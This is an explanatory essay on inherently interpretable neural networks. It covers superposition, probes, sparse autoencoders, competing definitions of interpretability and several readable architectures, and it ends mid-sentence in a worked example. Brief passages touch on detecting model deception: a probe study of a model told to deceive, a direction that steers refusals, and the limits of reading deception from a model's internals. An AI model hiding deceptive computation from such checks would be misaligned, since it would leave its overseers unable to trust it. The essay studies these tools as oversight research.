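# Inherently Interpretable Neural Networks: Whether They Exist and What Their Designs Guarantee

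## Why ordinary neural networks are hard to read

Inherently interpretable neural networks are designed and trained so that people can answer specified questions about them by examining their own computation. Post-hoc explanation is more common. In that approach, engineers train a network only for performance, and researchers then apply a separate method to find out how it works. Interpretable designs range from small models that add up one curve per input to language models with billions of adjustable numbers, and their makers claim different things for them. To judge these claims, readers need to know something about how an ordinary network works and why looking inside one usually reveals so little.

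A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the architecture (the arithmetic the network performs) and the training procedure, but not the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

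### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Such a list is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Small models use hundreds of dimensions, and the largest use tens of thousands.

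The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens using several attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to put on each of the tokens before it, then passes along a mix of their information in those proportions. In "Maria dropped the cup and it broke", a head might carry information about the cup to the position of "it". The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. ReLU, the simplest function in wide use, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

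Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector is a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If one leaves aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, the vector after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the initial look-up, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $k$ added. To predict the next token, the network holds one further vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. It multiplies $h_L$ and $W_y$ entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is the logit of $y$, its score as the next token, and a standard formula converts all the scores into probabilities.

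Because $h_L$ is a sum, every logit is a sum too. For a given input, we can calculate how much the MLP in layer 12 contributed to the logit for "Paris". This calculation is possible in every transformer, but it explains very little, because the arithmetic is the same whether the contribution reflects a stored fact, a word-order pattern or a correction to something an earlier layer added.

To read a network, people need to find parts of it that mean something. Single entries of the residual stream are poor candidates. Engineers could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so the choice of entries is arbitrary. Neurons are more promising, since ReLU acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result. In image networks, some neurons correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but this is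 rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single concept monosemantic. Looking at larger units does not help much, because attention heads are also polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers.

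### Three colours in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in activation space. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, offer an example small enough to check by hand. Two neurons have to record three colours. Red gets the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$: three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A colour made of the amounts $r$, $g$ and $b$ then gives the two neurons the values

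$$n_1 = r - \tfrac12 g - \tfrac12 b, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(g - b).$$

Each colour has its own direction, but neither neuron represents a single colour. The first neuron has the value $-\tfrac12$ for pure green, pure blue, or half of each. The second is zero for red, black, or any equal mix of green and blue. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would correctly conclude that both are polysemantic.

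A later layer can still recover the colours in some cases. The usual method is to measure how far the stored vector points along each colour's direction and apply ReLU to the three results. Pure red at full strength gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which ReLU correctly turns into $1, 0, 0$. Red and green together give $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the right colours come out at half their strength. When all three colours are at full strength, the arrows cancel and white becomes indistinguishable from black. A dark red with amounts $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with amounts $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ are also indistinguishable, because both are stored at the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$. Researchers call this effect of features on each other interference, and it stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

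That condition, sparsity, is plausible for language, where any one sentence touches very few of the topics a model has to handle. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed its effect by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

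The idea is popular, but it is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Giving a network plenty of neurons therefore does not by itself make them readable. Barez and colleagues do hold that superposition results from permissive architectures and is not a necessity, and much of the case for redesigning networks depends on that view.

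### Tools for a network that already exists

Post-hoc methods try to find meaningful directions after training. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the network uses that information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They have an interest in the point because they build a rival kind of model, but it does not depend on their work. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents mismatches both ways between what probes can read and what affects the answer, in an image model that counts objects. In the model's last layer, probes could read the count from tokens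 that no longer influenced the answer. In its middle layers, swapping in activations for certain tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. If superposition is real, those directions should be the individual features, but a good reconstruction does not show that they are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they trained accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent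 ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real language models, autoencoders with some components frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a feature. The researcher removes a part of the network, or fixes it at its average value, and measures how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined all three tools in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion weights, as it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features most closely aligned with a truth probe and, separately, the features to which the model's own answer was most sensitive. The lists shared only about 12 per cent of their entries. Removing features on both lists flipped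 between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The flips did not make the model more honest, since 86 of the 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements went from "True" to "False", whatever the facts. The study covers one model on one task, and its features came from an autoencoder, with the weaknesses just described. It still fairly illustrates the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, because most of what made the probe accurate had little to do with the model's answers.

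### Three grades of assurance

Claims about the inside of a network can have very different kinds of support, so it helps to identify which kind a claim has before considering how impressive it sounds.

Some properties hold for every input and every setting of the weights, because the equations force them. These are guarantees by construction. The additive model, one of the oldest readable designs, has such a guarantee. In the notation of Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, it computes

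$$F(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

with a separate function for each input. Take a model of house prices with one curve for floor area and one for age. If the house were twenty years older, the contribution of its floor area would stay exactly where it was, and no training data could make it otherwise. Training does draw the curves, though, and the guarantee would hold just as firmly if the curve for age were nonsense. A transformer's running sum is likewise a matter of construction, so a guarantee of the strongest grade can be nearly useless to a reader.

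A proved property has been shown mathematically to hold for one particular set of weights. The three colour arrows give an example. Adding equal amounts of red, green and blue to a mix leaves both neurons unchanged, and no other change to the mix does. So of all the mixes that produce a given pair of neuron values, exactly one has no negative amounts and at least one colour at zero. Any mix of at most two colours can therefore be recovered uniquely in principle, even if the simple ReLU read-out gets the strengths wrong. The proof covers infinitely many mixes without testing any of them. But it depends on where the arrows point, and would fail if green pointed the same way as red, so anyone who retrains the network has to prove the property again.

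Most published findings about large networks are measured properties, which researchers have observed on test inputs and which may not hold on others. The flip rates of Tiwari and colleagues are an example. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and did the removals on the other half, features on both lists still flipped more answers (12.2 per cent) than probe-only features (8.5 per cent), but the gap was narrower than in the headline figures. The equations don't determine what the rates would be for another set of statements.

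### Exclusive and complete specialisation

People who want to inspect, switch off or delete part of a network also need to know how the work is divided among its parts. Specialisation can have two properties that are easy to confuse. It is exclusive if a component does only one job, and complete if no other component does any of that job.

Suppose Ana is a payroll clerk. Her specialisation is exclusive if she does only payroll, and complete if nobody else does payroll. It can be one without being the other. If Ana does only payroll but a colleague handles half the staff, sending her home disrupts no other work, but half the salaries still go out. If Ana is the only one who runs the payroll but she also answers the telephone, sending her home stops both the salaries and the calls.

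A polysemantic neuron has several unrelated roles, so ablating it to remove one behaviour damages others. Incomplete explanations are harder to notice, because the evidence for a component's role usually comes from that component alone. For example, researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that can steer language models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures with the same effect may remain unidentified.

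An architecture fixes the axes, the number of parts and the paths between them. Training then picks the feature directions, which need not match the axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains polysemantic neurons by this mismatch. Engineers can try to fix more before training, for instance by passing every prediction through a layer of named concepts, or by dividing a layer into sub-networks and using only a few of them to process each token. To evaluate such a design, we need to know what it fixes in advance and what it still leaves to training.

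## Decide what "inherently interpretable" is to mean

Researchers have applied the word "interpretable" to decision trees, linear formulas, and language models in which only one layer has named variables. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed papers that used the word and found no agreed meaning. He asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model can be transparent in one sense and opaque in the others, so whether it counts as interpretable often depends on the definition.

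### Lipton's three senses

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and do every calculation in a reasonable time. People will disagree about what is reasonable, but Lipton expects their limits to differ by only several orders of magnitude, and large models exceed them all. A linear model with 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 multiplications, which would take a person 28 hours at ten seconds each. For Gemma-2-9B, the work for a single token would take almost three centuries at one multiplication a second. A decision tree with twenty levels can have over a million leaves, but a single prediction passes through only twenty tests, so Lipton suggests measuring the size of the model separately from the work per prediction. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than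 a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of supposedly readable models, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A linear model isn't decomposable if its features are anonymous or heavily processed. Even intuitive weights can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those inputs, vaccination can stand in for frailty, and a reader who takes the weight at face value will conclude that vaccines cause flu.

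Lipton's third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model can be proven to converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets, but there is no such proof for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term to mean that people can inspect the whole process from input to output, a definition that every network with published weights would meet.

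No one can simulate a language model by hand, and language models lack algorithmic transparency whatever their architecture. People who design interpretable language models aim for decomposability, usually of only some parts. Lipton warns that requiring decomposability can hurt performance even in simple models. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to compete with a neural network, and he cites his own work, in which linear models approached a recurrent network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

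### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the standard case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She thinks no single definition of interpretability can serve every field. She writes that designers usually make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what experts know about the subject.

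Rudin first argues that explanations lack perfect fidelity to the model they explain. In the work she criticises, the explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but if the two agree only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a close imitation can rely on different inputs. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

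This argument is strong against imitations of a network, but it doesn't apply to every post-hoc method. Ablating part of a network, for example, is an experiment on the network itself. Gao and colleagues grant that such experiments give more faithful results, but object that the findings are too fine-grained to explain the model's overall behaviour.

Rudin's second argument is that readable models need not be less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached, but an additive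 model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved performance significantly.

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect more such cases. With a finite dataset, many different functions often predict almost equally well, and she calls the collection of them the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple member. She presents this as a theory, not a proved result, and adds that the simple member may be hard to find because searching for the best small model is computationally hard.

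Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, prior offences or debt, and Rudin makes her strongest claims about accuracy for data of that kind. Her one neural network classifies birds. Its last stage compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see that two heads matched but not why. A language model starts with tokens instead of meaningful columns, so it has to learn any meaningful features it needs during training.

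### Whether a model of all language can be readable

That difficulty underlies the most direct objection to interpretable architectures, which is that training still determines what their parts represent. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of neural modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a small program such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number". Anyone can read the program, but each step is an ordinary neural network, and little guarantees that the one labelled "filter" filters. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, similarly warn that a network can have a separate structure for each feature's contribution and still produce contributions that reflect spurious correlations. In response, designers also constrain the training. This can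 help, but one has to measure whether it worked in a given network.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a substantially more readable alternative to today's networks probably does not exist. It first claims that every generally intelligent system we know of, animal or artificial, is made of many simple connected units. It then argues that matrices are the easiest of these systems to study, since brain cells fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of a single synapse can be a major undertaking. Finally, it attributes the remaining difficulty to the subject matter. Language can describe anything that exists or could exist, so any model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4 does will have complicated representations, whatever its components.

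The last step is plausible as a claim about how much a model must contain, but weaker as a claim about how that content is arranged. Three colours are about the simplest subject matter possible, yet storing them in two neurons made both neurons polysemantic. With a third neuron, each colour could have had its own. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how a network stores things, which designers can try to change. The essay allows for this when it concedes that current systems are probably not as interpretable as they could be.

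Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise the broader doubt that complex systems may resist mechanistic description altogether. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues a version of this. The commenter says that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, and that no human mind can hold all of it. Studying one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that invalidates it. Approximate answers run into self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

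The essay defends the goal of full understanding. It compares the alternative to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer with false assumptions. As evidence of progress, it cites 2022 research that traced one simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the MLPs. More recently, the author's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because the team trained new networks with very few connections to make them readable. It also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from these networks are much less readable than those in the chosen circuits, and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can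 devise. The evidence so far supports explanations of selected behaviours in small models.

The commenter's point about hidden structure is the most serious of these objections, but how serious it is depends on the architecture. The equations of the additive model of house prices prevent age from affecting the contribution of floor area, so nobody has to search for a hidden effect of that kind. A design can rule out hidden structure for some questions while leaving others as hard to answer as before.

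### Readable structure that nobody designed

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a common belief among people who build interpretable models, that only a model designed to be explained can be explained. A finding that Anthropic announced in July 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*, counts against the strict form of that belief. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a search inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not one of the interpretable designs, for directions that correspond to words the model might later produce.

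Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change there will shift the final vector at the same position and at later ones. The researchers calculate these shifts and average them over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

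Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ estimates the activation's average effect on the final layer. The usual vocabulary vectors then turn this estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what the activation tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one context.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model counted, and the lists included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other cases the lists contained signs that the model had detected a bug in some code or an attempt to manipulate it through search results. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. This intervention is better evidence than a probe could give, because it bears on what the model uses. *J-Space*,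 a write-up on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens has limits, several of which the paper points out. Most of the model's features lie outside the readable set. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method finds only concepts that fit in a single token. The model may be computing with something that amounts to deception even if "deceive" is missing from a list. Since an ordinary model also has some readable variables, designers who want to distinguish their models from it need to show that they can account for more of the output or that the names are more reliable.

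### Two recent definitions

Gao and colleagues' definition of intrinsic interpretability requires the readable components to lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. This excludes a separate explainer that runs alongside the model, because switching it off would not change the predictions. Ji and colleagues emphasise a looser requirement, that the model produce its explanation together with its prediction, although they also expect the explanation to rest on the network's internal representations.

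The path test depends mostly on its requirement that the path be "readable", since polysemantic neurons lie on the path too, but it includes no way to check that requirement. Gao and colleagues also count designs with a side channel as intrinsic. These designs pass some information through named concepts and the rest around them, which improves performance but leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

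Madsen and colleagues, of the company Guide Labs, give a more demanding definition, which they wrote for their language model Steerling-8B. It applies to one kind of explanation at a time, together with a set of permitted changes to the model or its input. For explanations in terms of concepts, it starts by writing the logit of a token $y$ as

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. A model is inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

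1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much a permitted change will move the logit, before anyone runs the altered model, with an error of at most $\xi$.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable accurately says what the variable encodes.
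5. Coverage: the variables in the explanation account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the remainder is reported openly.

Validity is the least familiar of these. Suppose we replace the word "not" with a blank to measure how much it affected a model's answer. An ordinary next-token model wasn't trained on blanks, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar blank more than the absence of "not". A model trained to fill in masked words has processed many blanks, so the comparison makes sense. This training helps with questions about input words but doesn't name the internal variables, so a model can meet the definition for one kind of question and fail it for another.

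Madsen and colleagues call the result a targeted guarantee for specified queries, not a claim about every neuron or attention head. But the conditions in this guarantee do not all have the same support. If the logit is a plain sum of concept contributions and a remainder, nativeness and exact agreement hold by construction for changes to the concept variables. Validity depends on what the training included. Interpretation and coverage are measured properties that can change on new text. The definition also leaves the two thresholds open, so a company that set $\zeta$ at 1 per cent could pass the coverage condition with a model whose concepts explained almost nothing.

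### Two networks with the same scores

To see how the definitions differ, suppose a firm trains a network to score job applications. The network reads each CV and computes the score as the sum of a contribution from experience, one from sports, and a remainder. Tom and Lena have equal experience, and both captained a football team. The firm's past managers preferred men, and the network has learned this preference from their decisions. The table gives the scores from this network and from a second one trained on the same data.

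| | Experience | Sports | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, Tom | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| First network, Lena | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Second network, Tom | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Second network, Lena | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

In the first network, the sports variable also encodes gender, so Tom gets a full point more for the same football. The network passes the test of Gao and colleagues because changing the variable changes the score. It also meets four of the five conditions from Guide Labs. The variable is part of the computation, and setting it to zero lowers Tom's score by exactly the predicted 1.8. The change is valid if the training data included CVs with no sport, and the coverage is complete because there is no remainder. The network fails only the interpretation condition, because "sports" is an incomplete description of the variable. Madsen and colleagues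 use the same pairing of sports and gender to illustrate leakage, where a concept variable carries information beyond its name. By Lipton's standards, anyone can do the final addition in their head, but the network is not decomposable because one of its parts has no accurate plain description.

The second network's labels are accurate, and it scores both football captains the same under "sports", but gender affects the total score through the remainder. Gao and colleagues would still class this design as intrinsic, since they accept side channels. Under the Guide Labs definition it fails on coverage unless the threshold is very low, because the named concepts account for only 10 per cent of Tom's score and 15 per cent of Lena's. For someone checking the firm for discrimination, this failure is less dangerous than the first network's, because a large remainder shows that something is missing,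 whereas the first network's explanation is complete but wrong.

The two networks also give the same scores throughout the table, but for different reasons. Sports makes up 60 per cent of Tom's score in one and about 3 per cent in the other, and each figure is correct for its own network. Madsen and colleagues raise this problem against post-hoc methods, since even a faithful explanation depends on which of many equally accurate models the training happened to produce. They propose fixing the list of concepts and the form of the sum in advance, so that every training run has the same interface. The firm's networks already share an interface in that sense, which lets us compare their explanations line by line but does not make them match. Rudin saw the variety of equally accurate models as a reason for optimism, since one of them may be simple. But it also means that when an applicant is turned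 down, a true explanation of one network's decision may not hold for another network that would also have turned her down.

A claim about either network would be easier to check if it included the question being answered and the kind of support for each part of the answer. For the second network, the claim might be that every score is by construction exactly the sum of two named contributions and a remainder, and that the named contributions were measured at 12 per cent of the average score on a thousand test CVs. Anyone can check the first part from the equations before training begins, but checking the second requires a trained network and a set of CVs.

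## Read off what an architecture guarantees before training

A design guarantees only the statements about its output that follow from its equations when every weight is treated as an unknown, and everything else depends on training. Looking for these guarantees works best when one considers a specific change, such as replacing an input or setting an internal variable to zero, because one can then work out on paper what effect the change must have.

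### One curve per input

In an additive model, suppose input $i$ changes from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while the others stay the same. All the other terms cancel:

$$F(\mathbf{x}') - F(\mathbf{x}) = f_i(x_i') - f_i(x_i).$$

In an additive model, a single curve determines each input's effect on the output, whatever the other inputs are. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, compute each curve with its own small neural network and train all the networks together. Each network takes one number and returns one number, so a plot shows everything it does. Agarwal and colleagues call these plots an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. They add that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are, which rules out most uses on raw pixels or tokens.

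The guarantee covers the sum, which isn't always the final output. A model that predicts a probability passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped function, so a contribution's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the sum. A contribution of 1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises one of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent.

Forbidding the inputs to interact can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data. In predicting California house prices, the additive networks of Agarwal and colleagues had an error of 0.562, compared with 0.492 for an unrestricted network. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the two scored almost the same, 0.830 and 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Designers can recover some accuracy by adding a term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of inputs, but a hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs, and each term added is another surface to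 inspect. Designers can also fix a little more before training, for example by building the network so that its output can only rise with a given input.

None of this determines which curves training will find. Suppose the seller and the surveyor both record each house's floor area, and their figures agree throughout the training data. Then $5x_1$, $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $105x_1 - 100x_2$ make identical predictions, but each has its own exact plots. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) shows that contributions that cancel each other, as in the third formula, can badly impair interpretation, and proposes a training penalty on correlated contributions. The penalty would remove the third formula. But *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that when two inputs are identical, a model with the penalty will rely on one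 of them, chosen arbitrarily.

Their own test was less extreme. They generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three variables, then replaced one of the three with a variable that had been used to compute it. The test error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. An additive model therefore lets us calculate exactly what it would predict if only the surveyor's figure changed, even where the data gave no basis for deciding what that prediction should be.

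### Coefficients that move with the input

Self-explaining neural networks keep the sum but let each coefficient depend on the whole input. In the notation of Ji and colleagues, they compute

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \alpha_i(\mathbf{x})\, x_i + \phi_0,$$

where the $x_i$ may be raw inputs or concepts that an earlier part of the network has learned. For any given input, the contributions $\alpha_i(\mathbf{x})\, x_i$ and the constant add up exactly to the output.

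By itself this guarantee is very weak. With a single non-zero input and no constant, any function can be written in this form by choosing $\alpha(x) = f(x)/x$. For $f(x) = x^2$ the coefficient is $x$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3 and the contribution is correctly 9, but the output is rising at a rate of 6 per unit, so the coefficient is only half the model's sensitivity. The designers therefore also train the network to keep its coefficients close to the true rates of change. If that succeeds, the coefficients predict the effect of small changes. But a training penalty encourages this match without guaranteeing it, so its closeness has to be measured in each trained network.

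B-cos networks arrive at a similar sum by changing what a neuron does. If the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1 and makes an angle $\theta$ with the input, the neuron computes

$$\text{B-cos}(\mathbf{x}; \mathbf{w}) = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\, |\cos\theta|^{B}\, \operatorname{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\, (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, an input 60 degrees away from the weights produces an output a quarter of the input's length instead of half, so the neuron responds strongly only when the weights and input line up. In the right-hand form, $|\cos\theta|^{B-1}$ is a fixed number once we know the input, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The design therefore guarantees that the product of these matrices turns this input into this output exactly. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have since adapted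 pretrained language models in the same way.

However, the matrix changes with the input. Suppose a neuron has $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$. The input has length 5 and $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, so the output is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$. The exact decomposition assigns all of this to the first entry and nothing to the second, whose weight is zero. Yet setting the second entry to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. The decomposition correctly shows how the original output adds up, but using it to predict the effect of removing the second entry gives the wrong result. In Guide Labs' terms, the contributions are exact, but the agreement condition fails for this change.

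### Plottable curves and known steps

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks place a learned curve on every connection and otherwise only add. With $n$ inputs, the basic form first computes $2n+1$ intermediate sums $s_q$, each with its own curve for every input. It then passes each sum through one more curve and adds up the results:

$$s_q = g_{q1}(x_1) + \dots + g_{qn}(x_n), \qquad f(\mathbf{x}) = G_1(s_1) + \dots + G_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}).$$

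Every learned piece is a curve that one can plot, as in an additive model, but here the sums pass through further curves, which lets the inputs interact. To multiply two inputs, for instance, the network can use

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2,$$

which needs four straight lines and two parabolas. All six plots would be easy to read. None of them alone would tell us whether raising $x$ raises the output, since that depends on whether $y$ is positive. With two inputs a reader can put the pieces together. With a hundred, the formula has 20,301 curves. Gao and colleagues note that people can sometimes prune a trained network down to a short formula, which would be a much better explanation than the plots. They also cite findings that these networks become slow, unstable and less accurate than ordinary ones as they grow.

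CRATE, a "white-box" transformer from 2023, starts from the purpose of each layer. Its designers chose an objective that rewards compact and sparse representations, and derived the layers as steps towards it. The attention step approximately compresses the tokens' vectors towards a set of learned subspaces. The step that takes the place of the MLP computes

$$\mathbf{z}' = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z} + \eta D^{\top}(\mathbf{z} - D\mathbf{z}) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\big),$$

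where $\mathbf{z}$ is a token's vector after attention, $D$ is a learned matrix, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ controls the sparsity. This is one step of a standard algorithm for rewriting a vector as a combination of a few columns of $D$. Whatever the weights, no entry of $\mathbf{z}'$ is negative, and the last term pushes small entries to zero.

We therefore know which operation the layer performs, which is more than we know about an ordinary MLP. But we don't know what any column of $D$ stands for, and nothing in the objective requires a column to match a human concept. Each layer also has its own $D$, so the layers are not successive steps in solving a single fixed problem.

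### A logit worked in full

Since the logits of a transformer are already sums, a language model can offer exact contributions if its designers give the terms of the last sum a fixed identity. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, do this by giving each word in the vocabulary several "sense vectors", usually 16, that are the same in every context. The final vector at position $i$ is

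$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is the weight that this sense gets. Each sense adds a fixed list of scores for the next word, multiplied by its weight. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", and another favours "replication" and "citation". Because the weights are never negative, a sense that favours "he" over "she" in one sentence cannot favour "she" over "he" in another.

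The same arithmetic applies to any model whose last step is linear in named variables. Suppose the final state of such a model is 0.8 of a direction called "sports", 0.3 of one called "law", and a remainder. For the next word "match", a unit of "sports" adds 2.0 to the logit and a unit of "law" adds −1.0, while the remainder adds 0.5 in total. The logit is

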